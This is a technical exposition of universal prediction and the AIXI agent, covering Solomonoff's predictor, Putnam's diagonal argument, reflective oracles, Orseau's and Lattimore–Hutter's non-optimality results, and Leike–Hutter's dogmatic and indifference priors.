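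A machine that starts in state 1 reaches state n without a return with probability 1/n². The output therefore begins with x₁…xₙ with probability at least 0.61/n². For a thousand symbols this bound is about 6 in 10 million, whereas a fair coin produces them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total relative entropy is at most about 0.5 + 2 ln n, so the average per round goes to zero. The longer the data match x, the higher the probability the predictor assigns to the machine being far from state 1 and continuing upwards.

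Every infinite sequence thus has a stationary predictor that learns it, so a predictor that learned every process learned by at least one stationary predictor would have to learn every sequence. Putnam's construction shows that no predictor can do this. It covers incomputable predictors too, if we allow the resulting sequence to be incomputable. The machine is a hidden Markov chain, a source that moves at random between unobserved states and prints symbols that depend on them. If we allow only chains with finitely many states, a single predictor can learn every process that at least one of these chains learns.

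A countable set of predictors never causes this difficulty, because a mixture's total relative entropy exceeds each member's by at most a constant on any data. M therefore learns, on average, every process that some computable predictor learns on average, even if the process is incomputable. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the stationary predictor for x is constructed from x and is computable only if x is.

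### Environments that contain other universal predictors

M's guarantees can also fail when part of the data comes from someone else who uses M. Suppose two people repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player uses M to forecast the other's next move and chooses the best reply. M's forecasts are incomputable, so moves that depend on them can be incomputable too. Neither player can then assume that the other is a computable source, so Solomonoff's theorem does not apply.

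Adding all the strategies that rely on M to the list does not solve the problem by itself. A mixture over the longer list is a new predictor, and the list may again be missing the strategies of players who use it.

Kalai and Lehrer had studied this difficulty in game theory in 1993. Their players approach a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to mixtures over that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes slow progress after 1993, with many impossibility results and solutions only for small classes.

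Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offer one solution. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program prints a 1 with probability above p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The answer must be correct unless the probability equals p, in which case it can be random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a diagonal contradiction. Take a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the definition permits a random answer.

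The strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle form a countable class that contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and best replies to that mixture. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to give the first solution for a rich class. Their convergence result was for players who do not know the game and use Thompson sampling, in which they draw a candidate at random according to its current weight and act for a while as if it were true.

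Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, find that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply one. They prove that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The strategies are limit-computable, as M's predictions are, and the players must use the same oracle. The shared oracle seems open to Miller and Sanchirico's objection about shared lists of candidates, because someone still has to explain how the players came to share it.

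### A computable predictor for a smaller class

M and the strategies based on reflective oracles are incomputable. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, instead narrows the class until a computable predictor can cover it. The class consists of primitive-recursive forecasters, whose programs must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. These programs always finish, and a program can list them all by checking their form. No program can list all the computable forecasters, just as none can list all the computable measures.

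In each round, a forecaster's loss is the probability it gave to the wrong symbol. Leshem's predictor averages the forecasters on the list, and a forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially as its losses accumulate. Forecaster e joins after 2ᵉ − 1 rounds, so only finitely many forecasters are active at any time. On every infinite sequence, after N rounds, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of forecaster e by at most

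2ᵉ + C√N (1 + ln(e + 2)),

where C is a fixed constant. This excess is the predictor's regret. It is sublinear, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For forecaster 10, Leshem's more detailed formula limits the regret to about 4,900 in the first million rounds. The bound makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from.

Leshem applies this to stationary data using Prediction by Partial Matching, a compression method that counts which symbols have followed each recent pattern. Łukasz Dębowski and Tomasz Steifer had shown that this method achieves the lowest possible long-run error rate on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable stationary ergodic source. Leshem proves that Prediction by Partial Matching is primitive recursive, so the new predictor achieves the same rate.

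The result extends to some sources that are not stationary. Suppose a primitive-recursive schedule decides which of finitely many independent sources prints the next symbol, and each source is computable, stationary and ergodic. Leshem's predictor can bring its average loss per round as close as we like to the lowest possible, without knowing the schedule or the sources. The noisy doubling blocks fit this description. Their sources are two coins of bias 0.9 and 0.1, so the predictor's error rate on them approaches 0.1. If we replace the second coin with a fair one, the lowest possible error rate keeps swinging between about 0.23 and 0.37, and the predictor's error rate follows it. The sources must be independent, because otherwise the output of one could help predict another.

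Leshem's predictor learns far fewer sequences than M, which learns every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, Leshem's predictor fails on some computable sequence, and Leshem shows that any computable predictor has an average loss of at least one third on some computable sequence. Even on a primitive-recursive sequence, Leshem's bound allows the total loss to grow like √N, whereas M makes only finitely many errors.

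Forecasters can also join extremely late. If the list orders programs by length, a 20-bit program may be near position one million and join only after about 2^1,000,000 rounds. By contrast, a 20-bit description adds only about 14 to the bound on M's total relative entropy. A faster schedule might shorten the delays, but the predictor would remain impractical because some primitive-recursive programs take extremely long to run.

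Leshem's predictor also need not learn the true probabilities. If a coin gives a 1 nine times in ten, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is a 1 with complete certainty. The predictor can therefore learn to guess 1 without ever giving it the correct probability of 0.9, whereas M's forecasts converge to that probability.

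## How AIXI learns about its own actions but not about untried ones (2000 to 2013)

In the results so far, the forecaster's choices do not change the data. This is often unrealistic. In Hutter's examples, a patient may die of the wrong treatment and a chess player may lose a game through one bad move. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to such problems by defining AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts with a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff's convergence guarantee carries over to the actions AIXI takes, but not to those it never tries.

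### Environments, policies and value

In each round t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A chess program might observe the board and receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 at all other times. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the next action for every history, and that action may be random.

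An environment gives the probability of each possible percept after each history and action. We write

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

for the probability that environment ν produces these percepts if the agent takes these actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment itself gives no probability. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The sources of the earlier sections are environments in which the actions make no difference.

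An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent discounts later rewards. Under geometric discounting with a factor γ below 1, the value of a policy π in environment ν after a history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E averages over the futures that π and ν produce together. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the next 22 rewards carry about 90 per cent of the total weight and the next 44 about 99 per cent. The number of rounds that carry some fixed large share of the weight is the agent's effective horizon. It stays constant under geometric discounting, but other discount schedules make it grow as the agent gets older.

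### How AIXI chooses

An agent that knew the true environment μ would only have to plan. AIXI does not know μ, so it plans with a mixture over all environments that are computable from below:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The weights can again be 2^(−K(ν)). They depend on the universal machine, so there are many versions of AIXI, just as there are many universal priors.

For an agent that lives for m rounds and does not discount, Hutter writes the whole definition in one line. In round t, AIXI takes the action

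aₜ = argmax Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum runs over the programs q that make the universal machine print the percepts e₁…eₘ when it reads the actions a₁…aₘ. This sum serves the same purpose as M does in prediction. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over percepts and choosing the best action, because the agent sees each percept before it acts again.

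The plan therefore accounts for what the agent will learn along the way. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action if the information it expects to gain is worth more than the reward it gives up. For this reason, many researchers assumed that a Bayesian agent correctly balances exploring with exploiting what it knows. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter's main claim was that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, though he could not yet say exactly what that meant.

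AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable. However, for any ε > 0 there is a limit-computable policy whose value under ξ is within ε of AIXI's.

### Convergence along the observed path

Hutter's on-policy theorem says that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows. For every computable environment μ and every policy π,

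V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1, where h is the growing history that π and μ produce. Hutter's book of 2005 contains a version in which the expected gap goes to zero, and Leike proves the version with probability 1.

The proof reduces acting to prediction. Once we fix the policy π, it and the environment together define a probability distribution over histories. A history's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's factors are the same with μ as with ξ, and ξ gives any percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives them, so π combined with ξ dominates π combined with μ. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the two merge strongly. (ξ is a semimeasure, but it becomes a proper measure if we count the end of the percepts as another possible outcome.) A value is the average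 of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values of π under μ and ξ differ by at most the disagreement dₙ, which goes to zero.

The theorem holds even if no program can compute the policy, because the actions are only inputs and the mixture doesn't have to predict them. This matters for AIXI, whose actions are incomputable.

### Environments that the observed path cannot separate

To choose well, an agent must also know what other policies would have earned. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI generally does not learn the value of actions it does not take. We can see why from the way the weights change. After a history h with actions a₁…aₜ and percepts e₁…eₜ, the ratio of the weights of two environments ν and ρ is

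[w(ν)/w(ρ)] · [ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)/ρ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)].

If ν and ρ assign the same conditional probability to every percept on the observed path, the second factor is 1 in every round. Their relative weights therefore never change, no matter how long the agent lives or how much their predictions differ for actions it has not taken.

A passive forecaster doesn't have this problem. Two sources may give the same probabilities for everything so far, but if they give different probabilities for the next symbol, observing it provides evidence for one over the other. Two environments, however, may differ only in the percepts that follow an action the agent never chooses, and then the agent gets no evidence to distinguish them.

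Hutter noted in 2003 that convergence of AIXI's predictions for the chosen action is not enough to make its choices approach the best ones. They would do so if its errors about alternative actions were at most a constant times its error about the chosen one, but he added that some relevant environments do not have this property.

### An example with two actions

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.6 each time. Action B leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and after taking B the agent can never return to A. The agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2.

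The value of B is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, and the value of always choosing A is 0.6. Waiting does not help, since choosing A gives no information about B. The agent therefore chooses A in every round. Both candidate environments give A a reward of 0.6 with certainty, so each keeps its weight of 1/2 forever. The on-policy theorem holds here, because the agent's estimate of its own value is exactly right from the start. But if B leads to 1, the agent falls short of the best attainable value by 0.4 in every round.

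Now let the agent return to A after one bad try. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bad try costs it one round, after which it earns 0.6 again. Its value after a bad try is 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54, and the value of B is

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.54 = 0.77.

This is more than 0.6, so the agent tries B at once and learns which environment it is in. The only change from before is that the agent can go back after trying B. Its beliefs and the possible rewards of B are the same.

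The initial probability matters too. The table shows how likely the good outcome must be before the agent tries B.

| Discount factor | No return from B | Return after one bad try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 60% | above 43% |
| 0.9 | above 60% | above 13% |
| 0.99 | above 60% | above 1.5% |
| 0.999 | above 60% | above 0.15% |

If the agent can return after trying a new action, a longer horizon makes a single lost round less important, and with a long enough horizon, any positive probability that the action is better is enough to justify trying it. A longer horizon makes no difference if the agent can't return, because a bad outcome then lasts as long as a good one.

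The table also shows that an agent can miss the best action without any trap. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance that B is good, the agent never tries B, even if it could return afterwards. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that a Bayesian agent can miss the optimum even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments, such as the two in this example, and gives them all positive weight.

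### What to require of an agent

Irreversible outcomes also make it hard to say what a good learning agent should achieve. In Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, an agent first chooses between two actions. One action leads to a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in another, and the other action does the reverse. No agent can come close to the best total reward in both environments, because any first choice leads to no reward in one of them, so AIXI's failure to do so is not a flaw in AIXI.

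Even without traps, the environment's complexity alone gives no useful bound on an agent's errors. Suppose exactly one of about a million actions gives reward 1 and all others give 0. Naming the right action takes about 20 bits. A forecaster who uses M makes only about 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program, but an agent may need a million attempts to find the right action, because the forecaster sees the correct symbol after every wrong guess, while the agent learns only that its latest action was wrong.

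The usual response, used in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), is to compare the agent's value after each history with the best value any policy could still attain in the true environment from that point. The difference is the agent's shortfall. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in every one of them, along the histories the policy itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all rounds so far goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, provided they become rare enough.

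Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent counts as optimal by this standard even after entering a permanent "hell", since no policy could do better from there. In the version of the two-action example with no return from B, an agent that tries B immediately is strongly optimal in both environments, whereas the agent that stays with A is not. Yet by the agent's own probabilities, trying B is worth 0.5 and staying with A is worth 0.6. An agent can therefore fail to be asymptotically optimal while acting reasonably on the available evidence, though its failure does show that experience need not correct its beliefs.

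### Orseau's proof

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and his later paper *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) covers a broad range of discount schedules. The failure affects every universal prior and comes from the on-policy theorem.

Leike gives a short version of the proof, using an environment μ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. "Explore" sends the agent on a trip without reward and then returns it to its starting point. A trip that begins in round t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trip lasts 66 rounds if it begins in round 1,000 and 132 rounds if it begins in round one million.

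1. Suppose that AIXI makes infinitely many trips in μ. At the start of a trip in round t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, so these values go to zero.
2. By the on-policy theorem, AIXI's own estimates at the starts of trips also go to zero.
3. All the percepts fit μ, which is deterministic, so the weight of μ never falls below its initial weight w(μ). In μ, staying is worth 1/2. AIXI's estimate for the policy of always staying is therefore at least w(μ)/2.
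4. AIXI always chooses the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate cannot go to zero. This contradicts step 2, and AIXI must stop exploring after some round T.

In a modified environment, exploring gives a reward of 1 for ever once round T and the last trip are over. This environment is computable, because T is a fixed number. AIXI sees the same percepts as before, so it takes the same actions and keeps getting 1/2 when it could get 1. Its shortfall is 1/2 in every later round, so its average shortfall approaches 1/2, and AIXI is not even weakly optimal in this environment.

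Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI eventually settles for its current policy because it expects too little gain from exploring further. The environment μ contains no trap, since the agent returns from every trip. But a long enough trip is almost as bad as a trap, because the agent discounts nearly everything that comes afterwards.

A Bayesian agent does succeed in some narrower classes. Hutter proved this for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided that the mixture covers only these environments and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The process is ergodic if the agent returns to every state in a finite expected time, whatever it does, so it can recover from any mistake. As the horizon grows, the reward lost to exploring becomes a vanishing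 fraction of the total future reward, much as in the last column of the table. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, the agent can fail even in this class.

### The impossibility result of 2011

Orseau's proof concerns Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount schedule is computable, as all the usual ones are.

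Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. If the policy played down three times in a row infinitely often, its value at the starts of these runs would be at most 0.5 · 0.9³, or about 0.36, so it could not converge to the optimal value of 1/2. For it to converge, there must be a round T after which the policy never plays down three times in a row. A second environment is identical up to round T, but after T, three downs in a row give a reward of 1 for the third down and every later one. The policy never plays those three downs, so its value is at most 1/2, while always playing down has a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

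The proof relies on the policy being deterministic, as Leike emphasises. An agent that chooses at random can avoid the contradiction. If it plays down in round t with probability t^(−1/3), independently in each round, its expected loss goes to zero because that probability does. But the probability of three downs in a row is about 1/t, which shrinks slowly enough for such runs to recur for ever. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that a suitable exploring policy with a bounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

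One of Lattimore and Hutter's two further negative results for deterministic policies is that a computable policy is not even weakly optimal. The proof resembles Putnam's diagonal argument. A second program can run the policy and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy always receives 0 when it could receive 1. This environment is about as complex as the policy, and Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the real world is usually so adversarial.

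The other result concerns agents that become more patient with age. If the weight of the reward in round k is 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent in round t gives half of its total weight to rewards from round 2t onwards. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this schedule. To detect some changes in the environment, the agent has to explore repeatedly, each time from some round t to round 2t. Each exploration takes up half of all rounds so far, so the average shortfall cannot go to zero.

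Under geometric discounting, however, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable exploring policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI therefore fails to meet a standard that another policy can meet under the same discounting.

### One prior over actions and percepts

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, so considering an action never changes the weights of the environments. In 2003 Hutter mentioned the alternative of giving actions probabilities too, which he had not been able to rule out. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a universal prior M to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single source had produced both the actions and the percepts. The idea has some appeal because a real agent is part of the world and obeys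 the same laws as its surroundings.

After a history h, joint AIXI predicts that action a will lead to percept e with probability M(hae)/M(ha). This is a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, but the weights now depend on a. When considering a, joint AIXI multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to a, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Candidates that assigned the action a relatively high probability therefore gain weight before the agent takes it.

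This can badly distort predictions about actions that the agent is almost sure it will not take. Suppose that, after a long run of A, two candidates remain. In the first, which has weight 0.99, the agent is working normally and will choose B with probability 0.0001, and B would give a reward of 1. In the second, which has weight 0.01, a fault is about to make the agent act at random, so B has probability 0.5, and the fault will also reduce the reward to 0. To evaluate B, joint AIXI multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of B under that candidate. After normalizing, the second candidate has about 98 per cent of the weight, and the expected reward of B is about 0.02. If actions were only inputs, the weights would stay at 0.99 and 0.01, and the expected reward would be 0.99.

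If the first candidate gave B a probability of exactly zero, it would have no influence on the prediction. The more certain an agent becomes that it will choose A, the more its forecasts about B depend on candidates it otherwise considers unlikely. A low forecast then gives the agent another reason to avoid B, which leaves the forecast untested.

The distortion arises only if some candidates link the agent's actions to the behaviour of its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter show that if every candidate consists of a separate policy and environment, with independent weights, the action drops out of the calculation and the result is the usual AIXI mixture, up to a constant factor. But M also contains candidates, like the fault, in which one mechanism affects both the actions and the surroundings.

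Joint AIXI also loses part of the guarantee for actions that the agent takes. The on-policy theorem holds for every policy because AIXI's mixture does not have to predict the actions. Joint AIXI uses M, which must predict them, even though they need not come from any source on M's list. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept copies the preceding action. By the earlier result of Lattimore and colleagues about copied bits, M fails to learn this rule for some sequences of actions, while normalised M learns every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

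The sequences of actions on which M fails are adversarial, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Even the positive result for normalised M applies only to the percepts that follow the actions taken. If an agent always chooses action A, the result does not guarantee that it can accurately predict what would follow action B.

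## Leike and Hutter's bad universal priors (2015)

AIXI's forecasts about actions it never takes come from its prior, and experience may never correct them. The choice of universal prior therefore matters more for an agent than for a forecaster. If a forecaster switches to another universal machine, the bound on its errors changes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no similar guarantee can hold for AIXI. Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails in some computable environment whichever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors under which it fails even at very simple tasks.

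### The mixing lemma

The main constructions use a short lemma. Take a universal mixture ξ whose weights are computable from below, and any environment ρ that is itself computable from below. For rational numbers q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1,

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture. A program can approximate ξ′ from below by approximating both parts. Every environment keeps at least q times its old weight, which is still positive, and ρ gains q′. Universality requires only that all the weights be positive, so it places no limit on how lopsided they are.

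In an example from Leike and Hutter, taking action α first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and taking action β first leads to 0 forever. If this environment has weight 0.999 in the prior, every policy that starts with α is worth more than 0.999 and every policy that starts with β is worth less than 0.001. The other 0.001 still covers every computable environment, including those in which β is the better choice.

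Such a prior does little harm to a forecaster, since the bound on the total relative entropy rises by at most ln(1/q), or about 6.9 for q = 0.001. But an agent that expects no reward from taking β will not take it, so it may never discover the mistake.

### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has a lifetime of m rounds, so that later rewards do not count, and two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary universal machine U computes percepts from a program and the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter build a second machine, U′, which treats the first m bits of its random input as a key s₁…sₘ and the rest as a program p. In round k, U′ passes the agent's action to U unchanged if sₖ is 0, and swaps the two actions if sₖ is 1:

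U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₘ) = U(p, (a₁ ⊕ s₁)…(aₘ ⊕ sₘ)),

where a ⊕ s is 0 if a and s are equal and 1 if they differ. With more than two actions, the key can shift them around in a circle.

The bits of the key are fair coin flips, so U receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. The percepts of the first m rounds therefore have the same probabilities for every sequence of actions. All policies have the same value, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

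Experience does not help either. Suppose action 1 has paid off in each of the first hundred rounds. Under this prior, the payoffs give information about only the first hundred bits of the key, so the agent still expects both actions to do equally well in round 101.

U′ is universal because, with a key of m zeros, it behaves exactly like U. But it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its design depends on m. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds. Leike and Hutter add that a forecaster has a similar problem. If the shortest program has more than m bits, the error bound exceeds m and guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. The indifference prior is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between acting and predicting than the dogmatic prior, which needs only a few extra bits.

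### The dogmatic prior

For the dogmatic prior, we first choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ for as long as every action agrees with π. After the first action that deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can check each action against π and approximate ξ from below, so the mixing lemma applies to ν. The new prior is

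ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the prospect of endless zero reward makes AIXI follow π as if it were an ideology. The proof compares following π with deviating from it after a history h in which the agent has always followed π. We take ε = 0.01.

1. ν starts with weight 0.5 and ξ with weight 0.005. Both have given every percept so far the same probability, so neither has gained on the other. ν therefore has 0.5/0.505 of the total weight, or about 0.99, and ξ has about 0.0099, no matter how long the agent has lived.
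2. ν and ξ agree about everything that happens under π. The value of obeying is therefore the same under ξ′ as under ξ, V(π, ξ, h).
3. If the agent deviates, ν predicts a value of 0. ξ may predict a value as high as 1, but it has only 0.0099 of the weight, so deviating is worth less than 0.01.
4. Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is above 0.01, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

In general, ν keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).

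In the earlier two-action example, an agent that could return from B became more willing to try it as its horizon grew. Under a dogmatic prior for the policy "always A", B is worth at most 0.0099 for every discount factor, because the possible loss is permanent. The agent would keep choosing A even if A's reward were only 0.02.

If the agent deviates even once, ν allows only one percept, with reward 0, so any other percept would refute ν and leave the agent with ξ. But the agent has a reason to deviate only when it already expects almost no reward from obeying.

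Leike later reworked the proof so that the mixture ξ doesn't have to be one of the candidates. Each environment has a copy that punishes deviation, and the prior gives 1 − ε of the environment's weight to the copy and ε to the original. The argument therefore also applies to Bayesian agents that consider a narrower class of environments, as long as the class contains the punishing copies.

### A difference of seven bits

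Leike and Hutter measure the distance between a bad machine and a good one by the number of extra bits one needs to simulate the other. The dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, to simulate the good one. For ε = 0.01, this is 7 bits, because −log₂ 0.01 is about 6.64.

A machine with this property might start by reading seven bits. If all of them are 0, it runs the rest of its input as the good machine would. Otherwise it does the same until the agent deviates from π, and from then on it prints only rewards of zero. The undistorted environments have 1/128 of the weight, so deviating is worth at most 1/128.

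If a forecaster switched to a machine whose programs are at most 7 bits longer, the bound on its errors on a deterministic sequence would rise by at most 7. With the same change, AIXI can get a reward of only 0.02 in every round when it could have had 1.

### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a bad prior for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate the value of their own policy. In each round it runs the verified programs, within fixed limits on their length and running time, and takes the action chosen by the program that reports the highest value.

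Leike modifies the universal machine so that, in round k, it first spends k steps looking for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would print a value of 2, which is impossible because values cannot exceed 1. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so it behaves exactly like the original machine and all the probabilities stay the same. But AIXItl's proofs depend on the machine's description, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl can therefore never prove that the impossible value will not appear, so it fails to verify even one program, whatever its limits, and takes no action.

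### Making AIXI imitate a policy

With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's value comes as close as we like to the value of any chosen computable policy π, in every environment, computable or not. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the first 44 rounds carries less than 1 per cent of the weight, so we only need to make the agent follow π in those rounds. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, and after each of them ξ gives π a positive value, since it always leaves some weight for environments that give high rewards from then on whatever the agent does. If we choose ε below the smallest of these values, following π remains optimal for the agent throughout the 44 rounds.

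This ε may be far smaller than 0.01, so the machine may need many more than 7 bits. If the agent has a finite lifetime, even an incomputable policy can be the only optimal one under some universal prior, because a finite table can store all the policy's actions over that lifetime.

The problem arises even in simple tasks. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep playing any machine whose average payoff is above zero. In a Markov decision process, such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop with a positive expected reward.

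Leike and Hutter also describe a prediction task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sequence is all 0s, and the policy π guesses 0 in every third round and 1 in the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of π never falls below about 0.3. For small enough ε, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π therefore follows π forever and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right.

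AIXI keeps guessing wrong in this task because it predicts that any other guess would end its rewards for good, not because it lacks knowledge about the sequence. Its forecasts for the policy it follows still converge, so it learns that two of every three guesses will earn nothing.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

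Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value at the start, before any history. *Universal Intelligence* presents the measure as free of subjective criteria. The sum equals V(π, ξ), the quantity AIXI maximises, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the agent and the measure use the same prior.

If the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. An agent that minimises expected reward under ξ gets the lowest score. A computable policy can come close to that score by storing this agent's choices for the first rounds in a table. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI follows it and scores almost as badly.

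We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Let a₁ be AIXI's first action, and give weight 0.999 to an environment in which a₁ leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a universal prior under which that policy scores as close to the maximum as we like.

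Hibbard (2009) had already argued, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that the measure needs a constraint on universal machines to be unbiased. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats the measure's dependence on the universal machine as one of two reasons to look for another definition. The other is that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) concludes more broadly that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because the performance also depends on what interprets the software.

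*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the theory of AIXI as today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. It also mentions that researchers still often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate another with an interpreter of fixed size. This reasoning holds for prediction, where a fixed number of extra errors becomes negligible over a long enough sequence, but not for AIXI, because a dogmatic prior can reduce the agent's reward in every round.

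### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the choice of universal prior, but Leike and Hutter found that every policy is Pareto optimal.

To see why, suppose that some policy σ does at least as well as π in every computable environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both can produce. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of h, then gives reward 1 in every later round if the agent takes the action that π takes after h, and reward 0 otherwise. Policy π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

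The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments the buddies of π. Every policy has buddies, even one that always does nothing, so every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike extended the proof to policies that choose at random by rewarding an action that π is more likely to take than σ is. The environment in the proof has only finitely many hidden states, so the result also holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

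Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concludes that AIXI has no known optimality property that is both independent of the prior and demanding enough to exclude some policies. He argues that we should regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds such a property.

### Where the dogmatic prior loses its hold

An agent that counts only the next reward still succeeds at sequence prediction. In the example with the sequence of 0s, such an agent soon learns to expect a reward of almost 0 from obeying π in rounds where π guesses wrong. The other guess has an expected reward of nearly 0.0099, because ξ gives it a probability close to 1 of being right. The agent tries it and earns 1, which refutes ν. A more patient agent keeps obeying π because it expects that disobeying would also lose it the later rewards from following π.

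Hutter's positive result for ergodic Markov decision processes also still holds, because no environment in that class can punish a deviation forever. But the result requires a mixture over that class alone and an unbounded horizon. AIXI's own mixture also includes the punishing environments, so AIXI can remain dogmatic even when the true environment is ergodic. And if the horizon is bounded, a long enough punishment is almost as bad as an endless one.

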